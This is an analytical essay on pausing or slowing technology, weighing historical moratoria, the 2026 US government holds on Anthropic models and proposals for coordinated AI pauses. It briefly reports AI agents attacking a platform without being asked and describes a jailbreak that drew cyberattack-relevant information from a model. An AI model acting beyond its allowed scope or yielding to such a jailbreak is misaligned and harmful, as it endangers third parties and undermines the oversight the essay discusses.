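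Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life on earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that it might have few natural predators, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. Several of them had wanted to build mirror cells. The group asked everyone not to try unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe. They gave no probability of disaster and thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

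Asilomar was an obvious precedent for the debate over mirror life, which scientists discussed there in February 2025 at a gathering for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting. The 1975 solution doesn't transfer very well, because Berg and his colleagues let most experiments go ahead once laboratories could contain them, and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria doubt that any containment would be reliable enough. They have mostly borrowed Asilomar's example of researchers raising the alarm about their own work.

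Past moratoria also left policies that governments could reuse. The United States went from the warning about mirror organisms to a funding ban in only 19 months, because officials could add them to the gain-of-function policy in a footnote. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work or purely computational designs, and 虎嗅网 reported in September 2026 that no government had yet outlawed the research. Scientists still disagree about whether banning it now is wise.

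This is a fairly clear case of earlier arrangements speeding up a later restraint. But the restraint meant giving up almost nothing, because nobody had a mirror bacterium and no company was selling one. The case therefore supports Dickens's argument for stopping early at least as well as it supports Grace's argument for practice.

### Whether pauses become permanent

Some opponents of pauses worry that they never end. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett distinguished moratoria that governments or scientists quickly lifted, including the recombinant DNA moratorium and the 2014 funding pause, from those that turned into indefinite bans. His examples of the second type included the nuclear test moratorium, which he saw as leading to the 1963 treaty, and the restrictions on cloning people and editing their inheritable genes.

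Barnett thought that an AI pause could easily become the second type, especially if ending it required proof of safety, which nobody knows how to give. Developers would also have more and better chips by the end of a long pause, and people would be afraid to end it because AI capabilities could then jump suddenly. He put the chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10% to 50%. He feared that enforcing such a ban for many decades would take something like a global police state, since the computing power needed to break it would keep getting cheaper.

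The actual lengths of past stoppages give some support to the worry.

| Stoppage | Planned length | Actual length | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year at first | 34 months | A burst of testing, then a partial ban |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until hazards were clearer or containable | 7 months | Containment rules |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | 60 days | 12 months | Research resumed |
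| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a review was finished | 38 months | Case-by-case review |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | A few months | At least 14 months | A ban on some of it |
| Old German reactors, 2011 | 3 months | Permanent | Closure |

Every stoppage here with a planned length lasted longer than planned, usually by a lot, so a proposed six-month pause would probably also run over. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident was the only one of the six that simply turned into a permanent closure, but it put the country back on its previous course. Germany had decided years earlier to give up nuclear power, and had extended the lives of its reactors only in 2010.

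Barnett's two types also don't fit these cases very well. The test moratorium collapsed rather than becoming a ban, and the treaty that came two years later allowed underground tests. The 2014 funding pause ended, but nearly nine years later the government banned funding for a broader set of experiments. A moratorium can end and still make a ban more likely, and whether that is a benefit depends on whether the ban is a good idea.

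The reason for a moratorium may help predict how it will end. Scientists stopped recombinant DNA work because they were unsure about a hazard, and resumed when they had learned to contain it. Many people oppose human cloning on ethical as well as safety grounds, and no safety test would change their minds. By that reasoning, a slowdown with a communal purpose, such as showing that a society can choose, would need an end date even more than one prompted by danger, because no discovery would settle when it should end.

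Berg and his colleagues asked for a moratorium until the hazards were better evaluated or there were adequate ways of preventing their spread. They did not ask for proof of safety. An AI pause could have a similar condition, but someone would have to define what it means to contain an AI system.

### US nuclear power

Barnett's other example is nuclear power in the United States, where building a reactor is legal but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990. He attributed this partly to regulators who could keep adding restrictions. If he is right, a technology can stop expanding without anybody deciding to ban it.

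Regulation raised the cost of building nuclear reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities had to redesign reactors they were already building, and they paid interest on their loans during the delays. But Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that over half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. Some of that supervision may have been a response to safety rules, so the share due to regulation is hard to estimate.

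Growth in demand for electricity had already slowed before the accident. Americans' use of electricity grew by about 7% a year until 1973, doubling every ten years. It then grew by about 2% or 3% a year, and at 2.5% doubling takes 28 years. Utilities found that they had ordered far more power stations than they needed, just as borrowing was becoming expensive. They never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1975 and 1978.

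The causes are a little easier to separate in more recent history. Between 2012 and 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed 14 new reactors. By 2025 utilities had completed only two of them, at a cost of more than $30 billion. They hadn't built the other 12 because cheap natural gas and flat demand made them a bad investment. When data centres began to need much more electricity, companies started paying to reopen old reactors. The licensing process may still have made new reactors too expensive, but it wasn't a de facto ban, since the commission approved 14 of them.

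Nuclear power shows that a technology can stall for decades, but it is a poor example of a temporary pause that nobody could end. It also counts against Barnett's fear of a police state, at least for a stall of around 50 years, since ordinary rules and bad economics were enough to stall nuclear power. The economics of AI are different. Companies are desperate to build it, so a slowdown would depend much more on regulation, and a rule that only raised costs might not stop anyone.

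Some American states did pass real moratoria on nuclear power, and these fit Barnett's argument better. Since 1976 California has forbidden most new reactors until the federal government approves a permanent way to dispose of their waste, which it hadn't done by 2025. Wisconsin and Kentucky passed similar laws in the 1980s but repealed them in 2016 and 2017. A moratorium can evidently last for decades when ending it depends on somebody else's progress, though legislators can lose patience and repeal it.

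### How much a few cases can show

This history covers the moratoria that people remember, which are the ones that worked or failed dramatically. Hardly anyone cites the long American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines. Proposals that came to nothing are even easier to forget. No major AI company stopped training after the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, so that attempt doesn't appear on lists of moratoria. The precautionary moratoria on seabed mining and geoengineering are still unfinished, and could end up either remembered or forgotten.

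Even without this problem, the sample is tiny. Suppose someone generously judges that restraint became easier after the moratoria on recombinant DNA, H5N1 and gain-of-function funding, and after the first ozone limits, but not after the moratorium on nuclear tests. If these five cases were a random sample, four out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. But they are neither random nor independent. The H5N1 and gain-of-function pauses both covered experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and the flu researchers reportedly modelled the H5N1 pause partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium.

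It is also unclear what "easier" should mean when two pauses are 38 years apart. A worry strong enough to produce one pause will often produce another, as may have happened with Anthropic's two pauses in 2026. To know whether the first pause helped, one would have to compare the paused technology with a similar one that people worried about equally but never paused.

The cases are better evidence of how restraint carries over than of how often it does. People created the ozone fund and the footnote on mirror organisms for one purpose and used them for another, in ways that can be traced. In both cases, somebody had kept an institution running in between, with a budget, a list of definitions and regular meetings. The test moratorium left no inspectors behind, and two years later the negotiators could agree to ban only the tests they could detect without inspectors.

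## Having the ability to slow down and using it

A government can keep the inspectors, legal powers and agreed definitions that a moratorium requires without ever declaring one. So people can consistently oppose pausing AI now and still want the ability to pause, and many do. Amodei, for instance, opposes a pause but signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement.

The ability to slow a technology down looks much easier to justify than an actual slowdown, because people keep the technology's benefits until someone uses that ability. So of all the arguments for slowing down, the argument for having the ability might depend least on how dangerous the technology is.

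### Who wants the brakes

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out in July with the names of 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models. A later version lists 1,386. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, as did several of Anthropic's founders. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down.

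Because the request was modest, people could sign it for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, sounded much more enthusiastic about what AI will bring, but wanted the tools to exist before anyone needs them. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI, warned that the work has to be international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

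Carlsmith finds the case for developing the ability to slow down ("building the brakes") stronger than the case for any particular slowdown. He points out that some opponents of restraint admit that humanity would survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, and without that ability they have no plan for surviving them.

A month before the statement, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark took a similar position in *When AI builds itself*, written for Anthropic's research institute. They thought it would be "good for the world to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Once systems for checking existed, they expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

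Stop the AI Race, the group behind the march that Sloan joined, has a simpler demand, that the head of each major lab publicly promise to pause if all the others do. Sloan thought Anthropic's wording expressed the spirit of this demand with a few extra clauses. Those clauses make a big difference, because Anthropic's expectation depends on mechanisms that nobody has built, while an executive could make the marchers' promise today.

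The marchers' promise also has gaps. Somebody would have to decide which labs are major and whether a rival's pause is credible, and one holdout would release the other labs from the promise. If there are six major labs and each independently has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all six join is only about 53%.

### What the ability consists of

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the British research group GovAI, describes an early scheme in which every developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development. The other developers are told about the failure and pause related work. They all resume only after somebody has analysed the danger, put precautions in place and confirmed that certain safety thresholds are met. The scheme could be purely voluntary, or rest on an agreement among developers, a single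 auditor who tests everyone's models, or a law.

Three years later, the big developers test their models, and some have paused their own work after a problem, but there has been no joint pause. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it. That is close to GovAI's idea, except that each company decides for itself whether to follow the advice.

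A working system for slowing down together would need at least a trigger, someone to decide, a way to check compliance, legal permission for competitors to coordinate, and rules for resuming.

Under GovAI's proposal, a failed test triggers the slowdown. Amodei has also suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland and his colleagues like waiting periods, and would also cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap or waiting period applies all the time, so nobody has to agree that a danger has appeared, but it also slows work that turns out to be harmless.

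In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes new legislation that would let the government block both training and release, with a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature, but he would still rather the government made them than the companies did.

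Checking compliance is probably the hardest part of a collective slowdown. Favaro and Clark note that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continues could take the lead. Past arms-control regimes took decades to build, which is a good reason to start work on verification before anybody wants to pause.

The obvious way to verify a pause is to count AI chips, since only a few companies can make the best ones. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up with them a little over two years into a pause, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. The estimate's confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, so the first figure could be between 17 months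 and nearly four years. Efficiency gains would also slow if fewer people were working on them. Carlsmith guesses that counting chips could make a pause credible for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

Amodei proposes placing "embedded evaluators" inside companies. These are outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee, and he compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic has begun working with some. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a violation at Anthropic can report it but can't fine anyone.

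Competitors who agree to hold back a product also look a lot like a cartel. GovAI named antitrust law as an important obstacle in 2023, and in September 2026 Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would still need government support for legal reasons. This problem seems easier to solve than verification. During Covid, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let competing medical suppliers coordinate under federal supervision, with some protection from antitrust claims. Somebody could draft a similar arrangement for AI and keep it until it is needed, as British officials did with their pandemic bill.

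Carlsmith calls permission to resume "green-lighting", and thinks people neglect it. Within one country, a regulator can review each company's evidence that its next model is safe while keeping the company's secrets. Rival countries have no neutral regulator like this. If the United States had to show its best methods to inspectors who might be working for China, it would assume China would soon have them, and any secret Chinese project would then speed up. So rivals may find it easier to agree to stop than to agree to resume, which makes it more likely that a pause will collapse or never end.

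### How much danger justifies the ability

The ability to slow down a technology may not be worth having if the risk is small, even though nobody has to use it. Maintaining the ability costs money, including inspectors' salaries, and somebody may use it for a bad reason.

Suppose a technology has a probability p of being dangerous, in which case it would do 100 units of harm. A slowdown prevents half of that harm but loses 5 units through delay. Maintaining the machinery for a slowdown uses 0.1 units. If the technology is dangerous, there is a 50% chance of a clear warning in time, and there are no false alarms. The last row also includes a 1% chance that somebody abuses the machinery and does 50 units of harm.

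| Choice | Value in units | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Build the machinery and slow down now | 50p − 5.1 | about 10% |
| Build it and wait for a warning | 22.5p − 0.1 | about 0.4% |
| Build it and wait, with a chance of abuse | 22.5p − 0.6 | about 2.7% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why having the ability to slow down is much easier to justify than using it. Waiting for a warning is also better than slowing down immediately as long as p is below about 18%. Many people with quite different beliefs should therefore want the ability to slow down without wanting to use it yet, which would explain how people who disagree about a pause could sign the same statement.

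The example also shows that the ability is worth having only if the risk is high enough. If the technology is certified safe, p is zero and the machinery is a loss. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) rejects the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI system. Someone who agrees and sees no other serious danger should put p very low, and could reasonably refuse to pay for any of this. Machinery that works for several technologies, such as a law that lets competitors coordinate in an emergency, would be an exception, because p then covers all of them.

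The value of the ability to slow down also depends heavily on getting a timely warning. If the chance of one is only 10%, the ability is worth 4.5p − 0.1, so p has to be above about 2.2% for it to be worth having, even without any abuse. Having the ability may also encourage people to go faster. A company could keep working towards a dangerous system because it trusts somebody else to stop the race in time.

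### The government holds of June 2026

All of this assumes that the ability works when somebody uses it. In June 2026 the US government twice held back AI models without much preparation.

Anthropic released two powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Just before the weekend, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order. According to *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

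The worry was a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. Accounts differ on what prompted the order. Wheatley reports that British government testers had announced good progress in jailbreaking Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive had phoned officials after his researchers got information from the model that could help with cyberattacks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had declined a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding of the risks and described the jailbreak as potentially narrow.

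The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access was due to start returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The hold had lasted about two and a half weeks. Meanwhile, the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and officials would approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

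These holds partly support Grace's readers who thought that a government could stop a few domestic companies quickly. Officials used a power designed for exports to shut down two models within days. But both holds limited who could use a finished model, and neither stopped any training. The order on Fable 5 also hit American users, whom it wasn't meant to cover. A rule written in advance for AI models might have been more precise.

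More permanent arrangements followed. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had started to decide which organisations could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that it gives approvals. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was describing the result as a "de facto" licensing system. The government had gone from an improvised order to a standing system in about four months, the kind of development supporters of the practice argument hope for. But outsiders couldn't read the rules, so they couldn't tell what would trigger the next hold or end it.

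### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay tests a different part of the ability to slow down, since the company stopped some actual training. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that pretraining would move from November to January. Anthropic announced the delay only 11 days after an initial public offering that *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) called the largest on record. So a company with new shareholders and eager competitors can stop for a while, at least if its chief executive wants to.

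The six-week delay probably did little to slow AI. Lifland and his colleagues modelled it and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay's length, though they think this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic stopped one training run while its research continued.

Anthropic announced a second measure at the same time, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The same forecasters estimate that this could have a larger effect than the first measure, though it sounds like less of a sacrifice. If the company repeated the wait throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about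 two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are very uncertain, and they assume repeated waits, so they aren't directly comparable with the figure for a single delay. Still, they suggest that anyone designing a slowdown should consider which activity to pause at least as carefully as how long to pause it.

The extra time may also have made Anthropic's next model safer, but the forecast doesn't measure that.

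An untried ability to slow down can evidently work, though crudely, when one government or one company is in charge. Neither the government's holds nor Anthropic's delay tested the international parts of that ability. No foreign competitor had to stop, no inspector had to look for a secret training run in another country, and no rivals had to agree on when to restart. There is still no evidence from AI about those parts, and the nuclear test moratorium, which had no inspectors, is not an encouraging precedent.

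### Who controls the brakes

The main objection to building the machinery for a slowdown is that somebody will control it. Officials who can approve customers one at a time can reward their friends and punish companies that have annoyed them. There is no proof that this happened in 2026, but it is hard to rule out, because without published tests or rules outsiders cannot check whether a hold had anything to do with safety. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described reports that the administration had told the federal body that tests advanced AI to stop publishing its findings.

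Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow AI development, but one of his biggest worries about using it is concentrated power. Regulation within one country doesn't worry him much. An AI regulator wouldn't need to own AI systems, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground planes without building any. Internationally, he expects much more pressure towards centralisation. Countries might merge their AI projects because they can't find a neutral inspector, or one country might use overwhelming military force to stop the others. Since algorithms leave less physical evidence than data centres, a serious attempt to catch people improving them in secret could also require frightening levels of surveillance.

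He also gives two replies. The first is that a race could itself leave one company or government with enormous power, so refusing to build brakes doesn't avoid the problem. This seems right, but it doesn't show which danger is greater. The second is that designers can limit the machinery for slowing down by splitting it between independent bodies, requiring transparency and making its powers expire. This reply is more useful, and the 2026 framework seems to have failed at least the transparency requirement.

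A related objection is that a slowdown protects the companies already in the lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a critic could call a cartel. Karpf thinks Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and observed in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market debut.

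Whether slowing down helps incumbents depends on the rule. A licence that every developer needs burdens a start-up more than a trillion-dollar company. But a speed limit on only the most capable models hurts the leaders, because smaller companies can catch up until they reach the same limit. Allowing competitors to coordinate is also risky, because those who meet to discuss a pause could also discuss prices. Governments can reduce that risk by attending the meetings and permitting coordination only on particular activities.

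### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The broadest argument for having the ability to slow down early comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if they had been easy to make, and Bostrom imagined a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with metal, glass and an electric current. Real nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but physicists didn't know that beforehand.

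Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably restrain governments, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would want to cause destruction. Bostrom didn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thought it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

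If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, humanity needs general abilities to police people and restrain states. It may need them before anybody can identify the danger, because institutions take years to build. These abilities would therefore be worth having even if a particular technology were harmless. The argument relies on the combined risk from the whole series of inventions. If one major invention in a thousand were a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, the chance of at least one among a hundred major inventions would be about 10%.

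One criticism of Bostrom's argument is that people have been inventing things for thousands of years without drawing a black ball. His supporters can reply that nobody would be left to report one, and that very powerful technologies are recent. These points weaken the evidence from history, but they don't show that the urn contains any black balls.

Another criticism is that measures meant to prevent a catastrophe could cause one. Bostrom considered an extreme version of preventive policing in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. In 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan had already guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting at least as long. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and 25% if it fell to one. These are one person's guesses, but if they are even roughly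 right, a world government built to prevent a 10% risk could easily create a larger one.

Bostrom accepted that even an unused system of this kind is risky, since somebody might turn it on. He suggested designing it to operate only with the consent of several independent parties. That helps if they stay independent, which is hard to guarantee over centuries.

The physicist David Deutsch disagrees more fundamentally. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that nobody can predict what people will discover, and that civilisations survive unforeseen dangers by creating knowledge quickly. On this view, using a general ability to slow technology might delay protective technologies along with dangerous ones. Bostrom's answer is to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the protective ones. But that requires knowing which are which, and the reason for wanting a general ability was that nobody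 knows where the danger will come from.

The case for modest preparations is therefore stronger than the case for Bostrom's most extreme ones. Governments can draft emergency laws, pay panels of scientists to look for new dangers and agree on how to call an urgent meeting, all without knowing how dangerous the next technology will be. They can add narrow but more intrusive measures for a particular technology when somebody has a specific reason to fear it. With a register of AI chips, for example, a government would know who owns the large data centres without monitoring what people say at home.

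## Slowing down as an exercise of collective choice

Sloan argued that a pause would prove humanity can make choices about technology. If humanity can't, Sloan wrote, "we are not as sovereign as we imagine", and a machine god called the market already runs the planet. Governments could keep inspectors and emergency laws for decades without ever using them to slow a technology down, and Sloan's argument is a reason to use them at least once.

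### What the argument needs

Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. People who can't refuse or delay a powerful technology don't govern themselves.
2. It is doubtful whether we can.
3. A successful slowdown would show that we can.
4. Self-government is valuable.

None of these premises is about danger. Sloan claims only that the argument works if AI is less than an existential threat, which is the second sense of independence (no catastrophe, only ordinary harms or uncertainty). But the same four steps would apply to a harmless technology, so the argument also covers the third sense.

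The argument needs a fifth premise, that knowing we can choose is also valuable, because the third premise is about finding out whether we govern ourselves and the fourth is about the value of doing so. Finding out that we govern ourselves doesn't make us do so, just as a blood test that finds you healthy doesn't make you healthy. The fifth premise is plausible if Grace is right that feeling powerless keeps people from pushing for a pause, but it makes the slowdown only a means to something else.

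The argument still holds when everyone knows the technology is harmless, and in one way it gets stronger. People who stop because they are frightened show only that fear can outweigh profit. People who delayed something harmless and lucrative, just because they would rather have it later, would show much more about their capacity for collective choice. The drawback is that the best demonstrations require giving up the most, since delaying a product nobody wants proves nothing. A trivial technology is therefore enough for practising collective choice but not for proving that people are capable of it.

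### Whether technology escapes political choice

The doubt in the second premise is much older than AI. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether a machine or a way of running an office. He thought technique had become autonomous. Once someone shows that one method works better than the others, there is nothing left to decide, because anyone who declines it will lose to those who adopt it. On this view, politicians mostly approve what technicians have already decided.

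The American political theorist Langdon Winner took a milder position in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He thought people had drifted into dependence on technology by adopting devices for small reasons, rearranging their lives around them, and later changing their goals to suit them. His remedy resembled a pause, in which a group could unplug a technology for a while, or leave it broken, to find out how much they depended on it and whether they liked what it had done to them. He called this "epistemological Luddism" because the aim was to learn from the interruption rather than destroy the machines permanently.

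Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a blunter version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job, and they argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for somebody else to do it. Their evidence is that inventors often independently arrive at the same idea at about the same time, as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 when they discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. In his reply, *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejected total determinism and argued that people can still push some technologies ahead of others.

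Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about where technology ends up, they haven't ruled out a slowdown, because a slowdown only has to change the timing, and they accept that resistance can delay a technology. In 2023, Barnett thought legal restrictions might well hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, and people who can postpone a technology for that long still have quite a lot to decide.

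Grace's 2022 essay, the most useful evidence on the other side, lists technologies that seem valuable but that people have slowed drastically over safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, some medical research, fracking, geoengineering, new recreational drugs, human cloning and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Genetic modification of people is a particularly good example, because many countries have held back without any explicit agreement, even though going ahead might have made them more competitive.

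Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to develop it as a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were then killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody decided to wait for penicillin, so the delay is good evidence against an all-powerful market but not evidence of choice.

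The list relies partly on guesses about what the technologies would have been worth, and some of them, such as nuclear power, stalled for several reasons at once. A bigger limitation is that Grace chose cases where people had a safety or ethical worry. These cases show that societies can refuse things that alarm or disgust them, but not that a society can put off something it merely doesn't want yet, as the certified-safe case requires.

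### How much a slowdown would prove

Grace and Sloan both support a pause, but Grace's list poses a problem for Sloan's argument. If people have already turned down human cloning, they have less need to prove that they can collectively choose to hold back a technology.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that society can hold back a lucrative technology when it wants to. Suppose also that an attempt succeeds 60% of the time if society has this ability, and appears to succeed 10% of the time if it doesn't, perhaps because investors happened to lose interest. An apparently successful slowdown would then raise this person's confidence to about 86%. Someone whom Grace's list had already made 95% sure would go up only to about 99%.

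A failed attempt would cut the first person's confidence to about 31%, and with these numbers the chance of failure is 65%. Weighted by probability, the possible rise and fall in confidence cancel out, as they do in any fair test, so nobody can expect in advance to be reassured. A failure might still be useful, because people who discover that they don't control technology could try to fix that. But if the purpose of the attempt is to get better at choosing, and not just to find out whether people have control, then this is the practice argument again.

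### Telephones in Amish country

For more than a century, Amish communities have deliberately chosen which technologies to use. The Amish are a Christian group of around 400,000 people, mostly in the United States. Each local church district of a few dozen families keeps its own rules, which members reaffirm twice a year, before communion. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the church kept telephones out of homes from about 1910, and later let neighbours share one in a shed outside. Members there may ride in a car but not own one. Many districts refuse grid electricity but allow batteries.

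The sociologist Donald Kraybill, who studied the Amish for decades, explained their compromises over technology by what each device would do to the community. A phone in the kitchen replaces visits, and a car lets people live further apart. So the Amish may keep a telephone out of the house even if it is safe.

The Amish are the nearest real example of restraint toward technology without physical danger. However, they do have a harm in mind, the weakening of their community, so showing that telephones cause no harm of any kind would require showing that they don't weaken the community. The Amish also aren't trying to prove anything, since their control over technology is a by-product of caring about something else.

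Limiting technology is easier for the Amish than slowing AI companies would be for a country. The Amish limit what they use while other people go on inventing, and they still go to modern hospitals. A neighbour who buys a phone doesn't gain a dangerous lead over them. Their limits also rest on unusually good consent, because people join the church by choosing baptism as adults, and most children of Amish parents do join. Even so, the telephone was one of the issues in dispute when some Lancaster members broke away around 1910, and people who leave after baptism can expect their old community to shun them.

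### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

A more dramatic example, Japan's abandonment of firearms, is mostly a myth. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, wrote in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan took up firearms enthusiastically in the 1500s, then abandoned them for more than 200 years and went back to the sword. The story appealed to people who hoped to get rid of nuclear weapons. But Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have rejected it because the archives record so many guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class had 200. A group of mountain villages with 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

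An order of 1588 told villagers to hand over all their weapons, but according to Enomoto, officials in practice cared mainly about who carried swords in public, because swords marked a man as a warrior. After a large uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back.

Perrin was right that gunsmiths made fewer guns. Those in Sakai, one of the main centres, produced 3,883 in 1653 and about 500 a year by around 1700. The government restricted sales, but much of the demand had also disappeared when the wars ended. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns took on new roles in peacetime, from tools to ceremonial objects, depending on who owned them.

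People did show some restraint in how they used guns. Historians believe that lords and villagers had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. Both sides mostly kept to it, even though they had the weapons to break it at any time. Villagers took guns to protests but fired them as signals. This restraint is impressive, but it was partly due to fear, since an order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used guns in a dispute over land or water.

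So Japan is a fair example of people limiting what they do with a technology, but not of people giving one up. Even if Perrin had been right, it wouldn't have helped Sloan much, because a military government made the rules, and people aren't governing themselves just because their rulers take away their guns.

### A bill to let democracy catch up

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building AI data centres across the United States. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the purpose as slowing AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Sanders objected to letting a handful of billionaires make decisions that will reshape the economy and the future of humanity. His complaint is very close to Sloan's, although Sloan blames the market rather than particular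 rich people.

But the sponsors also had reasons other than self-government. Ocasio-Cortez cited surveillance, sexual deepfakes, higher electricity bills and "existential harm". The moratorium would end once national safeguards ensured that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in the economic gains, and that AI doesn't raise utility prices, hurt communities or destroy the environment. A certified-safe technology would already meet the first and third conditions. It might not meet the second, because a harmless technology can still make only its owners rich. This fairness concern would support a tax at least as well as a moratorium.

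The pause would change what happens when Congress does nothing, so it could matter even if a Congress able to pass this bill could pass the safeguards instead. Companies can now keep building while lawmakers disagree, but under the bill they would have to wait, which would make them want an agreement too. Someone who thinks technology advances mainly because nobody gets round to deciding about it has a good reason to want this change, at least for a while. The risk is that Congress still doesn't agree and the pause never ends.

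*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance and that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China". By Sloan's standard, this could mean either that the country can't choose or that its representatives were able to choose and decided against a moratorium.

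### Public support as a condition

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement goes further than the bill in one respect, since it requires "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific agreement before anyone builds superintelligence. The institute counts 134,015 signatures. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His description fits the scientific condition well but leaves out the public one.

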